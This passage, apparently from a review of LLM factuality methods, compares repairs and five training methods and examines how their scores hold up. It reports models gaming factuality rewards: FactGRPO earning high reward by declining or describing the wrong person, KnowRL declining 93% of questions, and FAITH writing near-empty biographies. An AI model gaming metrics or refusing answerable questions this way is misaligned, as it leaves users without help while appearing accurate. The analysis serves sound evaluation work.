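Rewriting removed the problem from more than a quarter of the answers when Qwen was the judge, but had almost no effect when Gemma was. Gemma could register little improvement because it rated about 99% of the original answers as faulty, although human annotators had found errors in only 81%. Of the answers the annotators considered clean, Gemma passed 2.3% and Qwen 25.6%. Qwen may overstate the improvement, since models from the same family did the verifying and rewriting.

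The repairs still rank in the same order under each judge, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and keeping the least text. But a study that used only one judge could have reported a large effect or a negligible one, so a percentage-point gain measured by a single judge is weak evidence of how much a method would help. The ranking also doesn't show which repair readers would prefer, because nobody rated how useful or readable the repaired answers were.

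During rewriting, the system deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims and produced an accepted rewrite for only 913.

Many of the flagged claims may have contained no error. Among the claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, the verifier caught 86% of those marked as errors, but only 40% of the claims it flagged had been marked as errors. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as error-free. Some of those edits were probably justified, because *RT4CHART* found thousands of errors that RAGTruth's annotators had missed.

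### Five methods under the same conditions

Each method above has its own tests, usually run by its inventors. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked how well such results hold up by rebuilding five other training methods and applying them all to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The models wrote without retrieved documents, and the researchers scored the claims in their biographies with VeriScore. The last column counts a claim as correct only if it is also relevant to the request.

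| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO had a slight but statistically significant lead on a score that combines precision and recall for relevant claims. The lead was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims required for full recall from 20 to 23, and no method kept a substantial gain.

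Some gains had already looked doubtful in the methods' original tests. KnowRL's released model raised its score on short questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement. But the score excludes questions the model declines to answer, and it declined 93% of the 500 questions. Its correct answers fell from nine to two. FLAME's biographies were more accurate than those from ordinary training, but the claim that the method did not reduce helpfulness was not supported.

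FactAlign's released model is the best example of reducing errors without saying less. In its own kind of test, it made about as many claims as the original model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. But the score fell when Amatya and colleagues used the method to train a smaller model without part of the original training data.

FactGRPO shows how a model can collect reward without answering. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, the main part of its reward is

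$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

The formula doesn't account for what the claims are about. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. This part of the reward was 0.93 out of 1. In another case, the model had little information about Rangi Te Kanawa and supplied facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67.

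The comparison is demanding but not conclusive. The researchers trained each method once, updated only a small set of added parameters, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a similar reward based on VeriScore did reduce errors in biographies, but it also lowered general chat quality. The scoring is also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked claims by hand and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that produced long biographies, a bigger change than any method made.

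Amatya and colleagues did not test RHIO, RioRAG, the binary reward, FIDES or RAC, so their results don't show whether those gains would survive. They do show the need to check how many claims are supported, how relevant those claims are, and how often the model declines to answer. The binary reward does well on the first measure, since the number of correct claims stayed almost constant while the total number of claims fell by more than half.

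### Errors that these methods do not target

None of these methods specifically targets true facts joined into a false account. RAC and the repairs that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested check claims one at a time, so the merged biography of Dick Hanley could pass. The binary reward compares the whole text with the documents, but a page on the swimmer that doesn't mention his death would not contradict the coach's date of death. RHIO may help indirectly, because the bad examples used in training could include similar mix-ups. In one answer in its paper, GPT-4o mini gave British Blue cats the yellow eyes and white patches that the source listed as faults in Russian Blues. However, the researchers did not produce such mix-ups on purpose or measure how often the trained model makes them.

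Claim-by-claim checks can miss false causes and sequences too. The studies also don't measure whether a method preserves words such as "may" and "some".

The tests also do not measure whether citations point to the right passage. A method can raise the share of supported claims without correcting the citations beside them. If a repair replaces a claim with text from another part of the source, a previously correct citation may become wrong.
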